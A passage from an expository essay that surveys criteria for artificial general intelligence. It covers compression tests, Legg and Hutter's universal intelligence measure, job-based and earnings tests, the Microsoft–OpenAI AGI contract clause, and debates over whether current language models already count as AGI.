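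Small language models fail too. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) combines one with other prediction methods and compresses enwik8, the first 100 MB of enwik9, to 11.74 MB. The last Hutter Prize record for that file was 15.28 MB. But the 11.74 MB leaves out the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which take up about 500 MB. With them included, the total is about five times the size of the original file. The model may also have seen some of the articles in training, so Tacconelli tested the system on a document published after the training ended and got 0.723 bits per byte. The system clearly does more than reproduce memorized text, but a result on one new document can't show how much memorization helped with enwik8.

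The size rule prevents anyone from submitting a decompressor that contains all of enwik9, together with an empty compressed file. According to the Hutter Prize, an entry can still use a large neural network if the network starts untrained and learns from the text as it goes, since the decompressor then needs only the code for the network and its learning method. Tufazip works roughly like this, though Tom's Hardware reports that it adds a pretrained starter of 4.33 MB. It runs on two Nvidia B200 processors and takes about a week to compress the text and about a week to decompress it, according to the same report. *cmix-obias*, a 2026 submission to the prize, includes a much smaller pretrained component, whose weights take up only 23,002 bytes.

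So the contest measures how well a program can learn from 1 GB of text when it starts with very little. Whether it should reject a trained language model depends on what AGI means. If an AGI has to be good at learning, as Goertzel and Pennachin thought, it is fair to test how much a system learns from a limited amount of text. If it only has to do people's jobs, as in Mark Gubrud's description, it doesn't matter how much text it needed to learn them. A machine that could do all of those jobs but whose program took up 200 MB would fail Mahoney's test because of its size alone. A system could therefore be an AGI in Gubrud's sense without passing the test, whether or not any existing language model is one.

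### Compression and benchmark scores

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models that predict text better are also more capable, without applying the size rule. It compared about 30 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Models that needed fewer bits to encode text from outside the benchmarks had higher average scores, with a correlation of about −0.95 between bits and score. Among language models, then, compression is good evidence of whatever the benchmarks measure.

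The pattern doesn't hold when language models are compared with other programs. *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms* (2026) tested LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small language model, on text in eight widely spoken languages. Traditional compressors did considerably better, and on average the model's disadvantage was more than three times as large in other languages as in English. Ranking these programs by compression alone would wrongly place the compressors above the model, even though only the model can answer simple questions.

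The same study found that the model compressed some datasets worse than others even though it predicted them more accurately, which seems to contradict the link between prediction and code length. This may be because language models predict *tokens*, chunks of text that vary in length. Suppose a model uses 3 bits per token in a language where tokens average four characters, and 2 bits per token in one where they average two. It predicts tokens better in the second language, but uses 1 bit per character there and only 0.75 in the first.

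### Legg and Hutter's measure

A compressor only has to predict what comes next, but an assistant has to act. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, note that a powerful compressor might not easily become a general-purpose AI. They propose a measure for agents that act, which they call *universal intelligence*:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

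- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. It responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, and a reward is just a number.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program can calculate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. Legg and Hutter cap it so that it can't be infinite.
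- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has 1/1,048,576. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that follows the principle will tend to do well on their measure.

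Here is an invented case with only three environments and a maximum reward of 1 in each:

| Environment | K(μ) | Weight | Reward of agent A | Reward of agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 1 |

Agent A scores 0.25. Agent B scores 1/8 + 1/32, or about 0.16, so A counts as more intelligent even though B succeeds in twice as many environments.

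AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter, gets the highest possible score. As Mahoney summarizes it, AIXI behaves as if the shortest program that fits all its observations controls its environment. Finding that program means compressing the observations as far as possible, which is why Mahoney and Hutter connect compression with intelligence in general, not only with language.

### Objections to the measure

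Nobody can calculate Υ, because no program can calculate K for every input. Mahoney gives a short proof by contradiction. If such a program existed, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity of at least 10,000 bits. The second program would be shorter than 10,000 bits, but no program that short can print such a string.

Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a large sample of environments and replacing K with Leonid Levin's measure, which is computable and accounts for running time. This would be a reasonable approximation of Υ. Υ itself can't be used as a test because it is incomputable, but it could still be a correct definition, since a definition can be correct even if nobody can apply it exactly.

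A more damaging objection is that K depends on the programming language. Suppose that in another language the shortest programs for the three environments take 5, 2 and 3 bits. Agent A's score falls to 1/32, or about 0.03, and B's rises to 1/4 + 1/8, or 0.375. B is now far ahead, although neither agent has changed.

The usual answer is that the choice of language changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This is good enough for measuring the size of a large file, because 100 kB makes little difference to 100 MB. But in Legg and Hutter's formula K is an exponent, so a difference of 1,000 bits changes a weight by a factor of 2^1,000. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a bad choice of language can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence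 is entirely subjective. This is strong testimony, since Hutter designed AIXI and helped devise the measure.

Richard Loosemore made a different objection on the AGI mailing list in 2007. Goertzel had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, and used getting good grades at online universities as a practical example. Loosemore replied that only an intelligent being can say what counts as getting good grades, so a definition of intelligence in terms of goals relies on a judgement that itself requires intelligence. He thought this made both Goertzel's definition and Legg and Hutter's worthless.

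Legg and Hutter's formula avoids the problem because it refers only to rewards, which are numbers that need no interpretation. But the formula then covers every computable way of handing out rewards. Some of the simplest environments, which have the most weight, might only reward the agent for repeating an action. Somebody has to choose the environments if the formula is to measure something people care about, and that choice requires the judgement Loosemore described. Legg and Hutter's suggestion of measuring complexity relative to background knowledge, such as Wikipedia, is a choice of this sort. Still, Loosemore went too far in calling such definitions worthless, because people can agree on whether a student got good grades without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

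### Tests built on algorithmic complexity

José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test was an early practical test based on complexity. It consists of sequences to continue, much like those in IQ tests, and uses Levin's complexity measure to ensure that each has one explanation clearly simpler than the others. Legg and Hutter report that people who took it got plausible results, but they criticize it for being passive, since test takers never have to choose actions that change what happens next.

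*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to recent AI models. It estimates how complex a short sequence is from the outputs of a very large number of small programs. In one experiment, time-series prediction models had to supply the last digit of sequences of zeros and ones. Some sequences were random. Others, which the researchers call "climbers", looked irregular by ordinary statistical measures but came from a short rule. On the random sequences, every model was right about half of the time, as expected. On the climbers, Lag-Llama reached 70%, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached 50%.

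In other experiments, general language models had to write a formula or program that reproduces a sequence of numbers. For 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, a short program that keeps doubling also predicts the next number, while a program that just prints the list is no shorter than the list and predicts nothing. As the sequences became more complex, the models' programs became longer and many just printed the sequence, which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret as a failure to find the rule. The models they name, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

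These tests have an advantage over enwik9 because the testers can generate new sequences, so nobody can tune a program to one known file. But Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues report that a hybrid system based on the same principles as their test did better than specialised prediction models, and they used their own complexity estimates as the standard for correct predictions. A system that uses the same method as its marking scheme has an obvious advantage, so this result needs independent evidence, such as the system's performance on problems set by other people.

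## Jobs, earnings and practical tasks as criteria

Paid work provides problems that nobody designed to fit a theory of intelligence. A customer who wants a tax return filed or a roof mended usually doesn't care how the worker thinks. Several people have therefore proposed judging machines by what they get done.

### The employment test

In a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which a program passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The Foresight Institute quotes his suggestion that the fraction of jobs a program can do could measure progress. Nilsson then relaxed the test to require only the ability to automate jobs, whether or not anybody automates them, as Luke Muehlhauser explains in MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013). One reason for the change was that many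 of today's jobs will disappear, as buggy-whip making did.

Nilsson thought that passing the employment test was necessary for human-level AI, but he was more cautious about calling it sufficient. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes a passage in which he opposed building a special-purpose system for each job and argued for systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, as people can.

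His caution was justified, because a thousand programs, each built for one job, might together do most paid work. Adams and colleagues call this the "big switch statement" approach, in which simple software picks the right specialist program for each task. Such a collection could pass the employment test and still be unable to do a newly invented job.

Muehlhauser preferred the employment test to the alternatives he considered. He suggested listing the economically important jobs and giving machines a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. He admitted this was a bit unfair, because he doubted any one person could pass them all.

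Exams can also admit a system that should be rejected. The computer scientist Ernest Davis warns in a chapter for the OECD that tests made for people can give misleading results for machines, because their makers designed them to tell people apart. A written driving exam doesn't check whether the candidate can tell a child from a postbox, since every human candidate can, so a machine might pass it without that ability.

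### Coffee and college

In a 2007 interview, Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Ben Goertzel and others turned the remark into a test. Adams and colleagues, who include Goertzel, set out the rules:

- The robot starts outside a typical home, whose occupant has agreed to the test but has no connection with the developers and no special knowledge of AI.
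- It has to ring or knock, explain itself and wait for an invitation to enter.
- It then has to find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make coffee to the occupant's taste, and serve it in another room.
- It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

The robot must also cope with knocking at the wrong door or finding equipment missing. It might need to figure out that a drip pot works without its top but a percolator doesn't.

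A system with no body fails this test even if it can do every desk job in the world, though a defender might say that such a system isn't really general. Someone paralysed from the neck down is an undisputed example, because they have general intelligence but can't make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Passing is therefore not necessary for general intelligence. Adams and colleagues can accept this, because they proposed the test as an equivalent of the Turing test for *embodied* AGI. Even with a robot, a failure may be hard to interpret, since a weak gripper can drop a cup when the software chose the right movement.

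Goertzel's 2012 "robot college student" test requires a robot to enrol in a human university, take classes as people do and get a degree. It too rejects some capable systems. A university might refuse to enrol a machine, and a system that read all the textbooks in an afternoon and then got top marks would not have taken classes as people do. Many adults could not finish a degree either, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

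Muehlhauser ranked the college test as probably harder than the coffee test. The order is probably reversed for a language model without a body, because it can write essays but can't lift a kettle.

### Shortcuts that nobody foresaw

Adams and colleagues thought the coffee test would be "extremely difficult to cheat". A developer could store the details of every coffee machine on the market, but could not program the movements for every machine, container and worktop in advance. They argued that the only economical approach would be to build a robot that can learn, and that such a robot could learn other household chores too. They compared the robot to a ten-year-old, who could make coffee in most homes after a week of practice in different kitchens.

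This argument depends on a prediction about what developers will find affordable, and Muehlhauser gives an example of how such predictions go wrong. He writes that as an AI scientist in the 1960s he might well have taken a car like Google's driverless car as a sign that AGI had arrived, because it has to act on its own, at speed, in a complicated and uncertain world. But Google used what he calls "cheats" that he might not have thought of, such as mapping almost every road and car park in the country in great detail beforehand. The car could drive without being able to do much else, so anyone who had treated driving as sufficient for general intelligence would have wrongly counted it as an AGI.

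The pioneers of computer chess had considered this possibility. Muehlhauser quotes a 1958 paper by Allen Newell and colleagues, who thought a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect. They added that there might be a trick to chess, which would be to human thought what the wheel is to the leg, in that a wheel is very good for getting about but we learn almost nothing about walking from it.

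A company could try a similar trick today by recording people making coffee in tens of thousands of kitchens and training a robot on the recordings. The robot might pass the test but be useless in a bedroom. The tester could find out by asking it, without warning, to change a duvet cover. The developer could still cheat, but would have to prepare the robot for every chore a tester might think of, and at some point building a robot that learns would be cheaper.

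### Earning a million dollars

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million within a few months by selling things online, with little human supervision. It would have to research the market, design a product, negotiate with manufacturers and run the advertising. Suleyman offered this as a test of what he called "artificial capable intelligence", a stage before AGI, so treating a pass as proof of AGI goes further than he did.

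The test would wrongly reject many systems if passing it were a necessary condition for AGI. A capable machine might earn nothing because the law forbids it to open a bank account or sign a contract, or because its owner keeps it in a laboratory. This is one reason to judge a system by what it can do rather than by whether anybody uses it. Competition causes a similar problem even for systems that are free to trade. The first machine with a talent for online retail might get rich, but if a thousand copies of it sell similar products, they will drive down each other's profits, and the thousandth would fail the test despite being as intelligent as the first.

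An earnings test can also easily pass a system that isn't an AGI. Programs that only trade shares have made far more than $1 million. Suleyman's test excludes them by restricting the task to online retail, but a system could still pass by luck. If a mediocre system has a 1% chance of picking a product that becomes fashionable, a company that runs it 200 times can expect about two successes. The runs would put $20 million at risk, but a large company could afford that and publicise only the successes.

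Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has suggested a much larger economic test. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, he thinks the real sign would be the world economy growing 10% a year. Such growth would be hard to achieve with a shortcut. But the test would reject any AGI that few businesses had adopted yet, and the result would come too late for anyone who needed to know whether a new system was general.

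### A remote job set by a judge

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes the Turing-AGI Test. He thinks businesses claim to be close to AGI by setting a very low bar for it. His test gives a machine or a skilled professional a computer with internet access and ordinary software, including a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls and give it feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

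The work is remote, so a system doesn't need a body. The judge keeps the task secret beforehand, which makes it harder to prepare a shortcut. Ng contrasts this with fixed benchmarks, where developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to the published questions. He also wants to avoid rewarding deception. In the Loebner Prize, a contest based on the Turing test, machines needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges.

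The test can still reject a general system. A machine that does every remote job as well as an ordinary employee, but slightly worse than a skilled professional, would fail. Ng writes that it would be "a good thing" if every system fell short, because this would reduce the hype. That may be true, but it gives the organisers a reason to prefer a hard test, so they should check that skilled people can pass it after the same few days of training.

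Another problem is that one job is a very small sample. Suppose a general system can do 95% of the remote jobs a judge might choose, and a narrower system can do 60%. If the judge chooses jobs at random, the chances of passing under three possible rules are:

| Rule | General system | Narrower system |
|---|---|---|
| Pass one job | 95% | 60% |
| Pass all of five jobs | 77% | 8% |
| Pass at least nine of ten jobs | 91% | 5% |

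Passing a test of one job hardly distinguishes the two systems. Five jobs distinguish them well, but almost a quarter of the general systems fail. A test of ten jobs that allows one failure does better on both counts. However, ten jobs of several days each would take a month or more, and the human candidates would have to do them too.

### OpenAI's definition

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is close to Nilsson's test but also requires the systems to work largely on their own.

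"Most" could refer to the number of workers, the number of different tasks, or the money paid for them. Suppose desk work employs 45% of workers and earns 60% of all wages. A machine that outperforms people at all desk work and nothing else would outperform them at most work when work is measured by pay, but not when it is measured by number of workers. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI publicly defines AGI as a system that does most valuable *cognitive* tasks at least as well as a human. Under that definition, a machine doesn't need a body and only has to match people, whereas the Charter doesn't exclude physical work and requires machines to outperform people.

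The definition also doesn't say which humans the systems have to outperform. They could be average adults, typical workers in each job or the best in the world. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* adds that many jobs have no clear economic value, and asks whether anybody could measure the systems' performance at work if legal or ethical concerns kept them out of use.

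Whether a machine qualifies also depends on when the list of valuable work was made. If a machine translates documents for almost nothing, people will soon pay much less for translation. A list made before the machine arrived would include translation, but one made ten years later might not. If OpenAI kept updating the list, falling prices would produce the same AI effect that critics do. The list would fill up with whatever people still did better than machines, and no machine might ever qualify.

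Business Standard divides the definition into two requirements, breadth and autonomy, and applies them to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's president has suggested people may one day see as the arrival of AGI. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests automating work with several steps. Both scores are evidence about autonomy, but a system that completes 41.4% of a benchmark's tasks might be able to do much more or much less than 41.4% of the economy's paid work.

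### A contract that depended on AGI

For several years this vague definition had legal consequences. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and their agreement let OpenAI cut off Microsoft's access to its technology if OpenAI's board decided the company had achieved AGI. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations at the time, because people in the industry thought AGI was a fantasy. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some of them considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" but that Microsoft was too far behind in AI to refuse.

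OpenAI and Microsoft added a profit threshold in 2023. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes The Information's report that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder, also relying on The Information, calls the threshold an additional "Sufficient AGI" clause and puts Microsoft's share at $92 billion. The systems only had to be capable of generating the profits, and Microsoft had to approve the method for deciding whether they were.

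The companies' public announcements don't mention this threshold, so the evidence for it comes from press reports of private documents. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) provides some support for the amount, reporting that Microsoft planning documents from early 2023, disclosed in court, included a target return of $92 billion.

The profit threshold is a poor criterion for AGI. Alphabet made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody thinks its search engine is an AGI. An AGI might also fail to generate such profits if several competitors had equally good ones.

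Microsoft (2025) announced in October that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products through 2032, even if AGI arrived earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* complained that the companies had not said who would be on the panel or what criteria it would use.

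On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding on it had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft dropped the process and announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still last through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive.

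Neither company's announcement mentions AGI. Willison infers from the wording about payments that the clause no longer applies, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that the companies scrapped it. The newspaper quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying that the company "gave up exclusivity in return for certainty".

### Who pays for a wrong verdict

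A researcher who wrongly calls a machine an AGI may be embarrassed, but under the October 2025 terms, the same mistake by the panel would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, which Reuters puts at about 20%. Microsoft might also have lost its rights to research methods years early. If the panel had wrongly rejected an AGI, OpenAI would have had to keep making payments it should have been able to stop.

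The panel would therefore have needed to decide how sure it had to be. Let *p* be the probability that the system is an AGI, *A* the loss to Microsoft if the panel verifies a system that is not an AGI, and *R* the loss to OpenAI if the panel rejects one that is. Verifying has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and refusing has an expected loss of *p* × *R*. Verifying has the smaller expected loss only if *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *R*).

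Suppose wrongly verifying AGI costs Microsoft $40 billion because the verdict is final, while wrongly rejecting it costs OpenAI $10 billion because it can apply again a year later. The panel should then verify AGI only if *p*, the probability that the system is AGI, is above 40/(40 + 10), or 80%. If the verdict were reversible and each error cost $10 billion, the threshold would be 50%. The contract's terms therefore affect how much evidence the panel needs to verify the same system.

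This calculation gives both companies' losses equal weight, which neither company would do. In purely financial terms, OpenAI would gain from a declaration even if *p* were very low, and Microsoft would lose even if *p* were 100%. Before October 2025, OpenAI could declare AGI on its own, and Fortune reports that Microsoft worried it would do so prematurely. The worry was reasonable, because according to Futurism, OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is only one kind of work, so this would probably have been a false admission by the Charter's definition.

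The Decoder says the original clause was supposed to prevent one profit-driven company from controlling a world-changing technology. If so, wrongly rejecting a real AGI would also harm the public, because the system would stay under Microsoft's licence. OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to protect the public's interest, but the company it governed also stood to gain from a declaration of AGI.

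Reuters compares the clause to catastrophe bonds, which pay insurers after disasters. After disputes over vague terms, including a five-year legal fight following a hurricane in 2008, these bonds moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Wind speed is an imperfect measure of damage, and an insurer may suffer heavy losses even when the recorded speed is too low to trigger a payment. The parties accept some errors because they can agree on the reading. A false rejection shows that a trigger is a bad *definition* of what the parties care about, but they may still be right to put it in a contract.

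The $100 billion threshold was only partly an improvement of this kind. Accountants can check what a company has earned, but people can disagree about what its systems are capable of earning. The April 2026 agreement instead uses the dates 2030 and 2032, which require no judgment. AGI may still matter in OpenAI's other contracts. Before that agreement, Reuters cited a report by The Information that part of Amazon's investment could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI.

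## Criteria that individual people do not meet

OpenAI's Charter requires an AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. No single person does that, so if the requirement were necessary for general intelligence, no person would be generally intelligent.

This is the four-step argument with a person as the rejected system. The argument is usually weakest at step 2, the claim that the rejected system is general, but hardly anyone disputes that an ordinary adult is general.

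### Any task that a human can do

The inventor Ray Kurzweil sets one of the most demanding criteria. He told Science Friday that with AGI "basically a computer can do anything a human can do". TWiT, a podcast network, reports a version that requires AGI to match "what an expert in every field can do", all at once.

Kurzweil's mention of experts shows that by "anything a human can do" he means every task that at least one human can do. The phrase could also mean everything that one particular human can do, but every adult meets that standard, since they can do whatever they themselves can do. Suppose Ana can translate Greek and repair lifts, and Ben can repair lifts and perform heart surgery. Under Kurzweil's criterion, a machine would have to do all three, which neither Ana nor Ben can. No one can do anywhere near everything that eight billion people can do between them.

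In July 2022, Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* required only that a system be able to "understand or learn" any intellectual task that a human can. This is easier to meet, since Ana might be able to train as a surgeon. But most people could never learn to play chess like Magnus Carlsen. An ordinary adult might meet the standard if moderate competence at each task is enough, but not if they have to match the best human performance.

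### More than half of all jobs

In a 2022 online discussion, one participant suggested that an AI able to replace people in more than half of all current jobs would definitely be an AGI. Another objected that no one has ever been able to do half of all jobs, let alone better than the average worker. A superintelligence would pass such a test, but a machine with ordinary human intelligence would fail it.

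The proposal was an answer to someone who wanted a test that would show a machine was an AGI if it passed and rule that out if it failed. The objection shows that failing the proposed test doesn't rule out AGI, but it doesn't refute the claim that a machine that passed would definitely be one.

Another participant replied that they could do more than half of all jobs after about three weeks of training, if they understood every language and didn't have to do the jobs at the same time. Many people work as cashiers, administrators or assembly line workers, and those jobs aren't very hard to learn. Someone answered that this depends on how you count jobs.

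Suppose there are 1,000 occupations, and 40 easily learned ones employ 55% of all workers. A person who can learn those 40 could do the jobs of 55% of workers, but only 4% of occupations. Learning all 40 at three weeks each would take 120 weeks, so these figures describe what a person could learn, not what they can do today. If people and machines get the same training and the tester counts workers, many ordinary people might pass, and the objection that individual people fail the test would no longer apply.

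### One person or all of humanity

A defender of Kurzweil could say that his standard describes humanity as a whole. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) distinguish two things that people call general: the wide range of tasks an average educated adult can do, and humanity's ability to produce specialists in medicine, plumbing, chess or almost anything else. If Kurzweil's standard describes all those specialists together, Ana's failure to meet it doesn't count against it.

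This defence is consistent, but it compares one machine with eight billion people. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2026) connects human achievement with the enormous communities of knowledge that language makes possible. No one builds an airliner alone, for example. A machine as capable as one person would fail the collective standard despite having a person's breadth of competence.

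Comparing all machines together with all people together, as someone suggested in the 2022 discussion, would be fairer, but a pass would not show that any of the machines was general. The machines could pass with a separate narrow program for each task, like the "big switch statement" that Adams and colleagues warned about. Human specialists aren't narrow in that way, since a heart surgeon can also cook, drive and comfort a child.

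There is still a reason to expect more of a machine than of a person. People fail to learn most trades partly because life is short, but developers can train many copies of a machine at once. If a machine has had a thousand years' worth of practice and still can't do something most people learn in a month, that is some evidence that it isn't general.

Kurzweil's criterion also works well as a sufficient condition, because few people would deny that a machine that can do everything every expert can do is an AGI.

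### Tests meant only for machines

Strictly speaking, "every AGI passes this test" is a claim about machines, so a person who fails is not a counterexample. Matt Mahoney used this point to defend a compression test that people can't take.

A machine with exactly the abilities of an ordinary adult would be an AGI in the usual sense, but it would fail any test that the adult fails. Anyone who defends such a test as a necessary condition for AGI has to explain why that machine could not exist.

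No person can multiply ten-digit numbers in a thousandth of a second, but requiring an AGI to do so does little harm, because a developer can easily give a machine a calculator program. The requirement is also nearly useless, since a calculator could pass it. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the requirement to do half of all jobs, because being a computer doesn't give a machine the skills of hundreds of trades.

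### The *Nature* comment of February 2026

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego, which argues that AGI has already arrived. (Leon Bergen did not take part in the Turing test experiments by Jones and Bergen.) Erika Johnson, writing for the university, quotes Chen's summary: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too."

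Much of the comment consists of rejecting demands that its authors think people wrongly make of machines. The argument from human failure supports them in some cases but not in others:

| Demand | Do people meet it? |
|---|---|
| Never make mistakes | No |
| Master every field | No |
| Make revolutionary discoveries | Very few do |
| Move and handle objects | Most do, but some can't |
| Learn from few examples | Often |
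| Set one's own goals | Yes |

The first three criteria cannot be necessary conditions, because some people do not meet them. For movement, Chen and his colleagues cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Will Conner objects that Hawking still had a body. Conner says that people who consider a body necessary often mean that an intelligent being must receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. Hawking did that, so he is a counterexample only to a movement requirement.

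People do set their own goals and often learn from few examples, so the authors need other arguments against requiring these abilities. On goals, they compare LLMs with the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when someone asked. But anyone who thinks that general intelligence requires goals, as Conner suggests it might, can deny that the Oracle was generally intelligent. *Six misconceptions about large language models* similarly argues that to call today's LLMs AGI is to confuse competence with agency.

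On learning, the paper says that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a certain level is as good as one who needed only one. The two are equally skilled at chess, but Wang equates intelligence with how fast a system's ability grows, and by that definition the one who needed a year showed more intelligence.

A more reasonable version of the demand never to make mistakes is that a system should notice when its evidence is weak. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus, describes an experiment in which people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources. Their classifications often agreed, but when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers. Chen and his colleagues' observation that people have false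 memories doesn't answer this criticism, because people did better than the models in this experiment. Still, the experiment tested only one kind of judgement, and people are often overconfident about other things.

Even if every demand in the table is unnecessary, a machine that fails them may still not be general. Showing that it is general also requires positive evidence.

### The evidence that machines have arrived

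*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the comment's account of general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within them. "Sufficient" has no exact threshold, and the comment relies on clear cases such as people, who are general, and pocket calculators, which aren't.

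According to Johnson, they arrange the evidence in three tiers:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

The authors think the best LLMs meet the first two tiers, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. They are right about how we treat people, but the philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, says this is reasonable rather than biased, because we already know that a person has a human brain and grew up as we did, and this properly affects what we infer from their behaviour. He compares it to judging fruit by its appearance, which works in an ordinary grocery shop but not if you know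 that somebody has been putting convincing imitations on the shelves.

Suppose we are 99.9% sure that a stranger is generally intelligent before she speaks, but only 20% sure that a machine is. We need almost no further evidence from the stranger. To become equally sure about the machine, we need evidence that a general machine is about 4,000 times as likely to produce as one that isn't general. Maudlin's point justifies asking the machine for more evidence, but not for more ability. He goes further and says that behaviour alone could never be enough, because Ned Block's lookup table could produce the same behaviour without intelligence.

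Marcus and his co-authors doubt that the existing evidence is strong enough. They say developers increasingly train models on benchmarks or similar data, so a model can score well and then fail in slightly different conditions. Salvaggio similarly objects that building a system and evaluating it with the same tests is circular. His objection is strong for conversation, where developers train models to sound human, but weaker for programming because, as he concedes, code either runs or it doesn't.

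Marcus and his co-authors also cite economic evidence, including an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. This is weaker support, because the forecast depends on how businesses use AI as well as on what AI can do. They accuse Chen and his colleagues of redefining AGI, which they say originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. That definition fits the book by Goertzel and Pennachin, but Mark Gubrud's earlier use of the term was mostly about doing people's work.

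Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, thinks it is a mistake to compare people and LLMs as two black boxes. We don't fully understand how human minds work, but we know that LLMs work by predicting tokens, and he thinks this is enough to explain their behaviour without appealing to intelligence. To establish AGI, he would want evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully explain what it does.

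People meet this condition only because nobody fully understands the brain, and we would fail it if neuroscientists ever did. Vannacci could reply that people don't have to qualify, since the concept of intelligence comes from them. But the condition would still reject any machine whose workings explained its behaviour, however capable it was. Leon Bergen also disputes how much we know about LLMs, saying in Johnson's article that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building them.

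### Whether people are general

Chen and his colleagues assume that people have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does, which is roughly the view of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his public argument in December 2025 with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun said that human intelligence is highly specialized and that its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". He argued that people are bad at chess, for example, because they don't have enough memory to search many possible moves.

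Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialize to some extent, but said that the brain, like a Turing machine (an idealized computer), can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

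Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also doubt that the brain is approximately a Turing machine. Hassabis said that AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines too, but a month later he called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026). So even on his view, being an approximate Turing machine can't be enough to make something an AGI.

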